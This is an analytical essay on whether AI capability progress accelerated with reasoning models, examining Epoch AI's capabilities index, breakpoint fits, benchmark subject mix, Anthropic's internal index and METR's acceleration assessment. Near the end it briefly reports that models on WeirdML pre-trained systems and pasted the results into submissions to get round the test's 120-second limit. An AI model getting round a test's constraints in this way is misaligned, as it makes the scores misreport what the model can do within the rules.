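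Scores on two writing tests rose slightly, from 80.4 to 84.6 on Creative Writing v3 and from 7.70 to 8.03 on WritingBench. The score on Arena-Hard, which tests general user preferences, fell from 96.1% to 95.6%, but both results are too close to the maximum for the difference to mean much.

The model keeps its reasoning training when reasoning is switched off, so these figures mainly measure the benefit of writing the reasoning out. The earlier reinforcement learning may improve its answers in both modes. Alibaba reports that Qwen3-235B's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 70.1% to 85.1% during 170 steps of reinforcement learning, and the finished model scores 40.1% with reasoning off. Much of the gap therefore probably existed before reinforcement learning began, when the model had only practised on examples of long reasoning. The coding comparison is also slightly uneven, because with reasoning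 on, Alibaba removed the LiveCodeBench prompt's instruction to return only the program.

Smaller tests by other researchers suggest that the benefit depends on model size. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2025) tested two Qwen3 models on tasks linking ordinary sentences to formulas in formal logic. Reasoning made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model and sometimes lowered its accuracy slightly, while the 30-billion-parameter model gained up to 6 points. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), the newer Qwen3.5-27B's score rose with reasoning from 53.4% to 67.0% on a visual test where guessing gives about 50%. The 9-billion-parameter version's score rose from 49% to 51%, and the 4-billion-parameter version's fell from 58.6% to 54.0%.

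*Are Arabic Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports that reasoning helped with coding in Arabic but gave limited benefit on legal and medical questions. This is weaker evidence because the paper mainly compares a reasoning Qwen3.5 model with an older, larger Qwen2.5 model, and the two differ in much more than reasoning.

### Training on mathematics alone

If reasoning is a general skill, a model trained only on mathematics should improve in other subjects too. Huan, Li and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-14B-Base in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025). They trained one copy by reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct answers to mathematics problems. They trained two others to imitate a larger model's correct solutions to the same problems.

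The copy trained by reinforcement learning improved from 13.0% to 55.7% on the 2024 AIME. Without any training on science or code, it also improved from 42.6% to 57.7% on GPQA (0.61 logits) and from 29.7% to 40.6% on LiveCodeBench (0.48 logits). The science gain is about as large as R1's lead over V3 in science, while the coding gain is less than half of R1's lead in coding. Its scores hardly changed on medical questions (37.6% to 40.2%) and instruction following (69.2% to 70.0%).

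The copy that imitated long reasoning averaged 49.8% in mathematics, close to the 53.8% from reinforcement learning. But its average on four tests of conversation, common sense, instructions and factual errors fell from 45.7% to 21.1%, while reinforcement learning raised that average to 53.2%. Huan and colleagues found the same split among more than 20 publicly available reasoning models, most of which failed to carry their mathematics gains over to other subjects. A mathematics score is therefore a poor substitute for language tests, because two models can make the same jump in mathematics while one improves and the other declines on language.

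The paper's summary measure makes the transfer look stronger than it was. For each group of tests, it averages the percentage improvements over the base model and divides by the same average for mathematics, so a test on which the base model did very badly can dominate the result. On the conversation test CoQA, the base model scored 10.0% and the trained model 28.2%, an improvement of 182%, which accounts for 88% of its group's total improvement. All four scores in the group rose, but their average improvement is 29% of the mathematics average with CoQA and about 5% without it.

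### Gains outside mathematics and code

The strongest objection to attributing the jump to the mix of tests is that better reasoning also raises scores on knowledge and language tests. If so, an index weighted towards mathematics would only show a general improvement early.

The evidence supports part of this. R1 improved on V3 in every subject group of MMLU-Pro. Its developers were surprised that it also improved in the humanities and social sciences on MMLU, and they suggest that longer reasoning may help the model understand the question. During R1's training, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks raised MMLU-Pro from 74.1% to 83.8% and SimpleQA from 17.8% to 28.2%. Each gain is about 0.6 logits, close to the 0.7 that AIME gained at the same stage, although earlier fine-tuning on reasoning examples had already taken AIME to 59%. Scores on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with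 images, also rose from 69.1% with GPT-4o to 78.2% with o1, or 0.47 logits.

Raw percentages can hide knowledge gains when scores are near the maximum. On the logit scale, turning reasoning on raised MMLU-Redux scores by 0.44 for the smallest of the eight Qwen3 models and 0.43 for the largest, and all eight gains lie between 0.41 and 0.59. In percentage points, the gain was 11.0 for the smallest model and only 3.5 for the largest, which makes it look as if knowledge gains fade as models improve.

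But the gains vary widely between tests. In the same eight models, scores on the 2024 AIME rose about three to five times as much, in logits, as scores on MMLU-Redux. The ratio is similar between V3 and R1, where the average gain was 1.59 logits on the three mathematics tests and 0.41 on the three MMLU tests. Instruction following barely changed in Qwen3 and got worse in R1. Scores on short factual questions rose in English and fell in Chinese. Some of the rise on knowledge tests comes from their science questions, since the largest gains on both MMLU and MMLU-Pro were in science and mathematics.

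The objection is right about the direction in which most knowledge tests moved, but wrong about how far they moved. A knowledge index would have shown a jump when R1 arrived, but a much smaller one than a mathematics index would have shown.

### The two pairs on the ECI

Epoch AI puts V3 at 133.1 and R1 at 139.7 on the ECI. The 6.6-point difference is a third of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. In July 2025, Alibaba released separate Instruct (ordinary) and Thinking (reasoning) versions of Qwen3-235B, which score 139.0 and 144.8. The two models' 90% intervals do not overlap in either pair.

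The effective weights probably explain part of the size of these gaps. V3 scored 39% on AIME and 88.5% on MMLU. If two tests with those scores had equal slopes and noise levels, the current version of the ECI would give the mathematics test about 2.3 times the weight of the knowledge test in V3's estimate.

A single ability scale can explain some of the unevenness between subjects. With the slopes quoted earlier, a rise of 6.6 points in ability predicts a gain of 1.39 logits on ARC-AGI and 0.53 on WeirdML. The same rise in ability could therefore produce large gains in mathematics and small ones in knowledge if the mathematics tests had steeper slopes. The gaps between ordinary models are uneven too. In DeepSeek's comparison, V3 leads GPT-4o by 1.84 logits on AIME and only 0.17 on MMLU-Pro, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet leads GPT-4o by 0.62 and 0.29. The ratio between the two leads varies too much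 to serve as a baseline for a normal gain. One scale cannot explain a score that falls as ability rises, as R1's did on IF-Eval and C-SimpleQA, unless the fall is noise.

The gap also depends on which version of V3 is used. DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025, and Epoch AI gives the new version 137.1 points. R1 leads the original V3 by 6.6 points but the update by only 2.6, and the intervals for R1 and the update overlap.

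## The Epoch Capabilities Index

Comparing V3 with R1 shows what reasoning training added at one moment. Checking whether AI progress then sped up requires a trend over years, which the ECI provides by covering models from before GPT-4 to 2026. Epoch AI found that the best score on the index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. But the benchmarks in the index also changed over those years, and April 2024 was five months before the first reasoning models came out.

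### The benchmarks and their subjects

Ho and colleagues list 39 benchmarks with their release dates, although they give the total as 38 in the text. The table groups the benchmarks by subject. Some would fit under two headings, such as Cybench, which consists of computer-security problems that require both programming and independent action. In agent tests, a model carries out a task over many steps, for instance by operating a desktop computer.

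| Subject | 2016–2020 | 2021–2023 | 2024–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language, common sense and writing | LAMBADA, SuperGLUE, HellaSwag, WinoGrande, Adversarial NLI, PIQA | CommonSenseQA 2 | SimpleBench, Lech Mazur Writing, Fiction.LiveBench |
| Knowledge and science | TriviaQA, ARC Challenge, OpenBookQA, MMLU | ScienceQA, GPQA Diamond | none |
| Mathematics | none | MATH Level 5, GSM8K | Mock AIME, FrontierMath |
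| Coding | none | none | SWE-bench Verified, Aider Polyglot, WeirdML, CadEval, GSO-Bench |
| Agent tasks | none | none | OSWorld, Cybench, Balrog, The Agent Company, Factorio, OSUniverse, Terminal-Bench, DeepResearch Bench |
| Images and video | ARC-AGI | none | VideoMME, Visual Physics Comprehension Test, GeoBench |
| Mixed | none | BIG-Bench Hard | LiveBench |

Ten of the 11 benchmarks from 2020 or earlier test language, common sense or knowledge. Of the 22 that appeared from 2024 onwards, 15 test mathematics, coding or agent tasks, and none is mainly a test of knowledge. The mathematics tests also became harder, from school word problems in GSM8K to research-level questions in FrontierMath. The newer language tests are fewer and quite different from the old ones, covering trick questions, story writing and the understanding of long fiction.

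The selection rules explain much of this drift. Ho and colleagues took their benchmarks from Epoch AI's collection, which favours tests that are economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. Epoch AI therefore has to add new tests as models master the old ones, and these tend to cover whatever subjects developers are working on at the time. Epoch AI also requires scores between 0 and 1. This excludes rankings such as WebDev Arena, which use Elo ratings based on models' wins against each other. Indices usually measure people's preferences between two answers with ratings of that kind, so the rule probably favours tasks with checkable answers. The story-writing test is an exception, because it uses average marks on a scoring guide.

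Models can be tested on benchmarks released after them. GPT-4, for example, has a score on the mock AIME exam, which appeared 21 months later. Later benchmarks can therefore help measure earlier models, but the coverage is uneven. At the time of the paper, Epoch AI ran five of the benchmarks itself and tested many of the same models on most of them. Three of the five are mathematics tests, and the other two are GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified. The fit counts one error for every score, so benchmarks with more scores have more influence on the common scale. Mathematics accounts for 4 of the 39 benchmarks, or about 10%, but probably for a larger share of the scores.

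For many older benchmarks, Epoch AI relied on scores that developers published for their own models. It acknowledges that developers may publish only their best results, and it uses its own tests and independent leaderboards to limit the problem. If selective reporting inflated the estimates for the earliest models in particular, the index understates early progress and exaggerates the later speed-up.

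Ho and colleagues describe their set of benchmarks as "likely biased toward specific domains such as mathematics and reasoning tasks". They suggest that users fit the index to their own selection or give more weight to the benchmarks they trust. Such a selection needs enough models with scores on several of the same tests, which limits how far users can rebalance the subjects.

One of the paper's checks, designed to find out whether developers train their models for particular tests, also bears on the subject mix. Among benchmarks from 2024 or later, Ho and colleagues compared nine for which a major developer had published at least one result with ten for which none had. Estimated abilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group, or about 3 points on today's ECI scale. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large, with an average p-value of 0.22.

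The first group includes the mock AIME and FrontierMath, while the second has no mathematics test, so the check is mild evidence that estimated abilities do not depend heavily on mathematics. But it compares the average level of all models. If reasoning models did better on the first group and older models did worse, the average could stay the same while the jump between them grew.

### The bend in April 2024

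Ho and colleagues also tested whether progress had accelerated. They fitted two straight lines, joined at a breakpoint, to the scores of the frontier models. The best-fitting breakpoint was April 2024. The slope was 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after it, which is roughly 8 and 16 points a year on today's scale. The second slope was 1.95 times the first, just short of the factor of 2 they required to report an acceleration. When they added the sparse data from before 2023, the ratio was about 1.7 and the break came in mid-2024.

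Epoch AI later repeated the analysis with 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. Of these, 17 were on the frontier when they came out. The fitted curve was

ECI = a + bt + c · max(0, t − τ),

where t is the date and τ the breakpoint. The slope is b before the breakpoint and b + c after it. The last term starts from zero at τ, so the two lines have to meet there, and the curve can bend but cannot jump. Epoch AI tried 5,000 possible dates and kept the one with the smallest sum of squared errors.

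The frontier score rose by 8.3 points a year before the bend on 8 April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year after it, a ratio of 1.85. Epoch AI compared the line with a bend to a single straight line using AIC and BIC, two standard criteria that reward a close fit and penalise extra parameters. Lower values are better. The line with a bend scored 43.6 on AIC, against 48.8 for the straight line, and 47.0 on BIC, against 50.4. Epoch AI also resampled the data 2,000 times, and the line with a bend scored better than the straight line in 90% of the samples on AIC and in about 80% on BIC.

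| Quantity | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Slope before the break | 8.3 points a year | 6 to 11 |
| Slope after the break | 15.5 points a year | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the slopes | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

These results are fairly good evidence that the frontier did not rise along one straight line. They are much weaker evidence of how large the change was or when it happened. The interval for the date covers 17 months and ends 24 days before OpenAI released o1-preview. Epoch AI says the acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, but its estimate puts the change before they existed. Epoch AI also did not test a smooth exponential curve, which steepens gradually without a breakpoint.

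The slope before the break depends on a few early models with uncertain scores. Epoch AI usually requires at least four benchmark results per model, but to extend the data it accepted three for models from before 2023. Every frontier model had at least four. DeepMind's Gopher, the first of the 17 points, has a score of 104 with an interval from 82 to 110. Epoch AI says that leaving out the older data does not substantially change its conclusions.

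### False alarms

A fit with a movable breakpoint can usually find some bend in noisy data. To measure how often this happens, Ho and colleagues simulated models whose ability rose at a constant rate, apart from random noise, and benchmarks whose difficulty rose at the same rate. They tested each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and discarded scores close to 0% or 100%. They then estimated the models' abilities from the remaining scores and ran the breakpoint search on those estimates.

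The search reported an acceleration in an average of 38% of these tests, although none contained one. This false positive rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the period. The method found real accelerations quickly. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months if all models sped up. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend it as a warning system whose results need support from other evidence.

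With a 38% false-alarm rate, a detection is only weak evidence of a real acceleration. Even if the method caught every real acceleration, a detection would multiply the odds of one by at most 1/0.38, or about 2.6, which would raise a 50% probability to about 72%. The historical ratio of 1.95 was below the paper's threshold. The 38% rate does not carry over directly to Epoch AI's later analysis, which judged the bend by AIC, BIC and resampling, but that analysis searched for a breakpoint in much the same way.

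The simulations also leave out subject mix. All the benchmarks in them measure the same ability, so a model cannot improve in mathematics without also improving in knowledge. The 38% includes only false alarms from noise, and changes in the subjects tested could cause others.

### Separate lines for reasoning models

Epoch AI compared eight candidate curves in an earlier report. In September 2026, it instead divided the models into two groups and fitted a line to the frontier of each. It counted every model up to and including GPT-4.5, from February 2025, as non-reasoning, apart from seven named reasoning models, and every later model as reasoning. This misclassifies a few later non-reasoning models, such as the Instruct version of Qwen3-235B, but they set no records and so do not affect the line.

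Scores for the 13 record-setting reasoning models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, rose by 14 points a year. Scores for the 10 non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, rose by 6 points a year. The earlier analysis found a higher non-reasoning rate, 8.3, partly because it included models from before 2023.

When the first reasoning models appear, on 12 September 2024, the reasoning line is at about 137.3 and the non-reasoning line at about 132.6, a gap of 4.7 points. The reasoning line rises by about 14.2 points a year and the non-reasoning line by about 6.4, so extending them backwards narrows the gap by 7.8 points a year. They cross 4.7/7.8 = 0.6 years earlier, in early February 2024.

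This may explain why the earlier analysis dated the break to April 2024, though the explanation is an inference and does not come from Epoch AI. Suppose the index jumped by several points when reasoning models arrived, and then rose faster. A curve that can change slope but not jump has to steepen before the jump to reach the higher scores of late 2024. Its breakpoint therefore moves back towards the date where the trend lines from before and after the jump would cross.

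Epoch AI published the 17 scores behind the April 2024 result, so this can be tested. The first two rows below reproduce Epoch AI's fits. The other three are ordinary least squares fits to the same scores, with the date of the change fixed at 12 September 2024.

| Curve | Slope before | Slope after | Step | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 10.9 | 10.9 | none | 237 |
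| Bend on 8 April 2024 | 8.3 | 15.5 | none | 138 |
| Bend on 12 September 2024 | 9.1 | 16.8 | none | 159 |
| Step on 12 September 2024 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 7.1 | 161 |
| Step and bend on 12 September 2024 | 8.3 | 13.5 | 4.7 | 133 |

With the date fixed at the release of the first reasoning models, a pure bend and a pure step fit almost equally well. The bend implies that progress nearly doubled in speed, while the step implies a single gain of 7 points followed by a return to the old pace. A curve with both a step and a bend fits slightly better than the April bend, with the same number of fitted parameters. Its slopes differ by a factor of 1.6 instead of 1.85, and its step equals about seven months of progress at the old rate.

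The differences between the better fits are too small to choose between them. Three early models (Gopher, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) account for about 80% of the remaining error in the last row, so most of that error is unrelated to reasoning models. The point where the separate lines cross is only a rough guide to where the best bend will fall. In this older data, the lines cross in October 2023, but the best bend comes six months later. Three of the four record-setting models from February to May 2024 scored below the older trend, which delays the bend.

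The early date may also reflect faster progress in non-reasoning models from early 2024. In the September 2026 data, GPT-4 scores 126.2 and Claude 3 Opus, which set the next record almost a year later, scores 126.5. Over the following year the non-reasoning frontier rose by 11 points, to 137.6 for GPT-4.5. If GPT-4 is left out, the line fitted to non-reasoning models rises by 10.8 points a year instead of 6.4. The reasoning line is then only 1.3 times as steep, although it still starts almost 5 points higher.

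Starting the line right after a slow year makes the pace that followed look faster, and there is no good reason to leave that year out. But much of the difference between 6 and 14 points a year comes from a single model. The April date probably reflects both a recovery among ordinary models and a sudden jump that the fitted curve could not represent.

The mix of subjects could matter most for the step, since R1 gained most over V3 in competition mathematics and programming contests. The steeper slope is harder to explain by the mix, because a one-off gain in a few subjects would not keep adding points from September 2024 to June 2026. The mix could have kept the slope high only if scores in the heavily weighted subjects kept rising faster than the rest, or if the list of tests kept shifting towards the strengths of new models. Both are plausible, given how the list changed up to 2025.

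The uncertainty for individual models is also large compared with the step. Epoch AI gives a range that should contain the next frontier model 90% of the time. For ordinary models in mid-September 2024, the range ran from about 127 to 138, so o1-mini's 136.6 was within it. The full o1 was the first model clearly above the range, scoring 142.7 in December, when the upper end was about 139.

Scores have kept rising since. Epoch AI's page on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra listed the model at 167 in September 2026, slightly above the 165 that the reasoning line gives for its release date. A chart by the website Globaia, which uses Epoch AI's data, shows 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. The line gives about 168 for that month, with a range up to 174, so the new score would be at the top of the range expected from the old pace. The comparison is approximate because refitting can shift scores by a few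 points. One high score is also not enough to tell whether the slope has changed or the model is unusually strong.

### Anthropic's version of the index

Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, AECI, and uses it to judge whether AI is speeding up the company's research. The choice of tests matters because the result feeds into safety decisions. The index could give a false alarm if progress speeds up only in the subjects it covers, and it could miss a real acceleration if it leaves out the subjects that are speeding up.

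The two indices appear to cover different mixes of tests. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, says he could not get a clear explanation of the difference. His best guess is that Anthropic's version contains more coding and agent tasks, while progress in mathematics has more influence on the higher end of Epoch AI's. He gives Anthropic's version more weight because he expects coding agents to matter more than mathematics in any feedback loop of AI improving AI. If he is right about the contents, Anthropic's version also favours the company's strengths, since Claude models are relatively strong in software and weak in mathematics.

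Anthropic reports the results in its system cards, the technical documents that accompany new models. A discussion of *Over eight months of progress in two*, a LessWrong post, quotes the card for Claude Opus 4.7, a model from April 2026. Anthropic had fitted a line with a slope of about 13.6 points a year to eight of its frontier models, up to Opus 4.6. Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months of extra progress. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above it, which Anthropic considered within the normal error. Opus 4.7 came after Mythos Preview but scored lower, so it did not advance the frontier or directly affect the slope ratio.

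Later cards reported a higher pace. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, the Claude Opus 5.5 card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times and the Haiku 5.5 card about 1.7 times.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then worked with Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026 to examine the question. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main result, that scores on Anthropic's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Globaia's summary of the report gives the slopes as about 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 after. Using more than the index, METR judges that Anthropic now improves its models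 on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

The comparison period begins at about the time of the bend in Epoch AI's index. METR is therefore testing whether progress sped up again, and its result is not evidence for or against the first speed-up. METR also counts the reasoning models of late 2024 and most of 2025 as part of the old pace.

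METR's ratio is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card mainly because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. These models also help show whether progress jumped once or settled into a faster pace. As thezvi points out, the public models alone could be read as showing one jump at Mythos and no other change of pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule that out. They do make a single jump less likely, but they cover only a few months, and Anthropic's description of its data limits how closely outsiders can check them.

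According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that its own index may exaggerate the real improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check. METR also noted that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. The first warning also applies to Epoch AI's index.

The result also depends on which models are compared. Globaia reports that the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR added models from other developers. METR suggested that Anthropic may have been behind its competitors in 2025 and since caught up, in which case the lower figure is closer to the true acceleration of the field. METR's other explanation was that the other developers may have tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks. If so, those models looked better than they were and 1.4 is too low, but choosing different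 benchmarks might remove that advantage.

Outside readers have limited evidence for choosing between these explanations. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and according to Infobae, METR said the redactions removed most of the evidence it found most useful. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's researchers also disagreed among themselves on some points, and that Anthropic plans to publish its own analysis.

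Epoch AI's index is a partial check because it scores Anthropic's public models on a different mix of tests. In the Epoch AI data of September 2026, the company's best score rose from 126.5 for Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to 146.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, or about 13 points a year. It then reached 162.5 with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or about 22 points a year. The second rate is 1.7 times the first, close to the ratio in the Haiku 5.5 card, so the faster pace does not seem to come only from Anthropic's choice of benchmarks.

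Over the same months, the highest score from any developer stayed close to its trend of 14 points a year. Sonnet 4.5 was 3 points behind GPT-5 when it came out, while Fable 5 set a new record. This supports METR's first explanation, that part of Anthropic's acceleration was catching up. The ratio of Anthropic's later rate to its earlier one also depends heavily on Fable 5. If the data end with Claude Opus 4.8, which came out 12 days before Fable 5, the rate after September 2025 is only about 16 points a year, or 1.3 times the earlier rate.

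## Four measures tested for acceleration

The speed-up in the ECI might come from the particular tests in the index, or from fitting a curve that can bend but not jump. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures and compared how well each predicted later scores. On three measures, curves that allow progress to speed up predicted better than a single straight line. On the fourth, a test of machine-learning programming called WeirdML V2, the straight line did best.

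| Measure | Underlying results | First forecasts use data up to | Best-predicting curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | Benchmarks in many subjects | June 2024 | Separate lines for reasoning and other models |
| METR's time horizon (logarithm) | Mostly software tasks | January 2024 | Separate lines |
| Mathematics index | Individual questions from several mathematics tests | September 2024 | Separate lines |
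| WeirdML V2 index | 17 machine-learning tasks | January 2025 | One straight line |

The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Its logarithm rises in a straight line when the doubling time is constant, so acceleration on this measure means the doubling time has shortened.

### Building the mathematics index

Epoch AI built the mathematics index from results on individual questions. They come from MATH Level 5 (the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark), the mock AIME exam, all tiers of FrontierMath, and MathArena, a project that tests models on recent competitions. The formula is the same as for the ECI, but with a question in place of a benchmark:

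probability of a right answer = σ(a(θ − b)).

Here θ is the model's mathematical ability, b is the question's difficulty, and the discrimination a is how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. To fix the scale, the researchers set a = 1 and b = 0 for the question of median difficulty among those that the most models had attempted. A model with θ = 1 has a 73% chance of solving that question and a 95% chance of solving an equally difficult question with a = 3.

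Because each answer is either right or wrong, the fit minimises cross-entropy instead of squared error. Each result adds −ln(p) to the total, where p is the probability the formula gave that result. If the formula gives a model a 90% chance of answering correctly, a right answer adds 0.11 and a wrong one 2.30. Minimising the total can push a question's discrimination towards infinity when every model above some ability solves it and every model below fails. The researchers therefore penalised extreme values, choosing a penalty that kept 95% of the discriminations within a factor of 10 of the median.

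In this kind of fit, a question's weight in a model's ability estimate is proportional to a²p(1 − p), where a is the question's discrimination and p is the model's chance of solving it. Mid-range questions count most, as in the ECI, but each question counts separately, so longer tests have more influence. If all questions have equal discrimination, 1,000 questions that a model has a 97% chance of solving carry more than twice the weight of 50 questions that it has a 50% chance of solving.

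The leading models of mid-2024 still scored below 10% on the mock AIME exam, so it shows little of the progress made before then. Combining easier and harder questions largely solves this problem. MATH Level 5 is easy enough to measure progress among earlier models, while FrontierMath is hard enough that the best models can still improve on it. An acceleration in the combined index is therefore harder to dismiss as the rapid rise in scores that a single difficult exam shows once models reach its middle range.

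Faulty questions also do less harm at this level. Epoch AI puts the error rate in the original FrontierMath at 43% for Tiers 1–3 and 40% for Tier 4. If a wrong answer key makes every model fail a question, the fit gives that question a very high difficulty, and it has almost no influence on the ability estimates. Those failures still lower a whole-benchmark score, so the ECI needs a correction for the errors.

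Finally, the researchers stretched and shifted the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, as on the ECI. For instance, if the two models had abilities of 1 and 5, each unit of θ would become 5 points. This rescaling can't create or remove an acceleration, but it means the index's points per year can't be compared with the ECI's. The same is true of the ECI's own subject versions.

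### The eight curves

In the formulas below, t is the time in years since the first observation. Epoch AI orders the curves from slowest to fastest implied growth.

| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | a + bt | Constant |
| Separate lines | One line for reasoning models, one for the rest | Constant within each group, with a possible jump between them |
| Line with an optional bend | One line, or two joined lines if BIC favours them | Changes at most once |
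| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Increases, but by less and less |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Increases by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Increases at a rate that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Increases by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Increases without limit as t approaches t₀ |

The last five can speed up gradually, without a breakpoint. This improves on Epoch AI's earlier study of the ECI, which compared only a straight line with a bent one.

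### Predicting later scores

A curve with more adjustable numbers will usually fit known data better, even if the extra flexibility only fits noise. Epoch AI therefore judged the curves by their predictions, using an expanding-window test. It fitted each curve to the earliest data and predicted the later scores, then added one more observation and repeated the process until the data ran out.

Suppose the scores at half-year intervals are 100, 104, 108, 115, 122 and 129. A straight line fitted to the first three predicts 112 for the fourth, which is 3 points too low. Fitted to the first four, it predicts 119 for the fifth, again 3 points too low. Fitted to the first five, it predicts 126.3 for the sixth, 2.7 points too low. The line gets steeper each time but still predicts too low. If the last three scores belong to reasoning models, a separate line for those models can't be fitted until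 two of their scores are known, but it then predicts the sixth score exactly.

For each cutoff, Epoch AI calculated the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared prediction error. It gives large errors more weight than a plain average does. Errors of 1 and 5, for example, give 3.6 instead of 3. The researchers calculated it for the next score alone and for all scores within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. They chose the six-month error as the main measure in advance, because six months was long enough for a real forecast but short enough for the limited span of the data.

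They also repeated the analysis on four versions of each dataset, and the main conclusions held in all four. One version contained only record-setting models, and another only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two gave the best available score for every day, either held flat between records or interpolated along a line from one record to the next. The interpolated version guards against mistaking more frequent releases for faster progress.

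To test how secure each winning curve was, the researchers left out one observation at a time, or a tenth of the daily data. A curve joined the group of best performers if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. With 20 or fewer observations, beating the winner in one trial is enough, so a single unusual model can bring a curve into the group. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate technique rather than a formal statistical test.

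### Acceleration on three measures

Separate trend lines for reasoning and other models gave the best predictions on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. The reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others. This agrees with the refit of the ECI's record scores, in which a jump and a change in slope together fitted slightly better than either alone.

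Several other accelerating curves also predicted well on each measure, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate. Six months is too short to tell such curves apart. Suppose an index stands at 150 and is rising by 14 points a year. After six months, it would reach 157 on a straight line and 157.5 on a quadratic curve whose annual rate increases by 4 points each year. That half-point difference is well within the uncertainty of a single model's score. After three years, the difference would be 18 points, with the straight line at 192 and the quadratic at 210.

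The success of the smooth curves also weakens the link to reasoning models, because those curves have no break in September 2024. The separate lines had an advantage over the other seven curves because they used each new model's type as well as its date. The test also kept later scores out of each fit but not out of the choice of curves. The researchers knew by 2026 that reasoning models had mattered, but nobody forecasting the ECI from data up to June 2024 could have known to draw a second line.

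The size of the acceleration also depends on the method. Epoch AI had earlier fitted a trend with a bend but no jump, and found that growth in the time horizon sped up by only 40% in October 2024. The evidence for some acceleration on these three measures is good, but I would put much less weight on the estimate of "two to three times".

 

### WeirdML V2

In WeirdML V2, a model must write a program that trains a small machine-learning system on unfamiliar data. In one task, the system must recognise a shape from 512 points, some of which are noise. In another, it must put nine shuffled pieces of an image back in place, and in a third, it must predict the results of beginners' chess games from the moves. The program runs on a single graphics processor with 12 GB of memory and must finish within 120 seconds. The model receives the program's output and accuracy and can revise the program four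 times, and the best of the five submissions counts.

To turn the accuracies into an index, Epoch AI first corrected for guessing and for tasks where 100% is out of reach:

corrected score = max(0, (accuracy − guessing rate) / (ceiling − guessing rate)).

On the chess task, always guessing a win for white gives an accuracy of about 50%. If the ceiling were 80%, an accuracy of 65% would become a corrected score of 50%. The rest of the method matches the mathematics index, except that the fit minimises squared error because the corrected scores are fractions rather than right-or-wrong results.

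A single straight line predicted the WeirdML index best. WeirdML is an automatically graded programming test, so neither its subject nor automatic grading can explain why it differs from the other three. Epoch AI suggests the cause may be the test's unusual restrictions. Models get only five attempts and no external tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on this kind of work.

This is plausible because some answers take much longer to mark than others. R1-Zero's training involved about 5.3 million answers. If marking each one meant running a program for two minutes, marking alone would take about 177,000 hours of processor time. A large developer could provide that, but comparing a number with a known solution takes almost no processor time. Slow marking also limited DeepSeek's training of R1 on software tasks.

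Later runs with a coding agent test the tool-related part of the explanation. The agent let models explore the training data and try out programs before submitting anything, but they still had only five scored submissions. WeirdML reports that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 87.9% with the agent and 76.4% without it, while GPT-5.5 scored 88.3% with it and 84.9% without. Most of the gain came from doing well more reliably, not from new records on individual tasks. On some tasks, the models also trained a system in advance and pasted the result into the submission. This avoided the 120-second limit but rarely produced a record score.

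The standard test therefore understates what these two models can do with tools, and by quite different amounts. Results from two models of similar age can't show whether tools would have changed the trend. That would require running models from 2023 and 2024 with the same agent to see whether they gained less than the newer ones.

### Too little early data

The other possible explanation is that progress on WeirdML did speed up, but the data cover too short a period to show it. Epoch AI had only about one year of results from before reasoning models. WeirdML leaves out models older than mid-2023 because most of them could not take in enough text to attempt the tasks.

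Suppose an index rises by 7 points a year, a new record appears every three months, and each score has a random error of about 2 points. Five records over one year give a slope with a 95% range of roughly 2 to 12 points a year, so a later rate of 14 would barely stand out. Eleven records over two and a half years narrow the range to between 5.5 and 8.5. The contrast between the two slopes in Epoch AI's ECI data also depends heavily on whether GPT-4 is included.

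The expanding-window test also started late for WeirdML. Its first forecasts used data up to January 2025, four months after o1-preview's release, so the data used for fitting already included any jump in September 2024.

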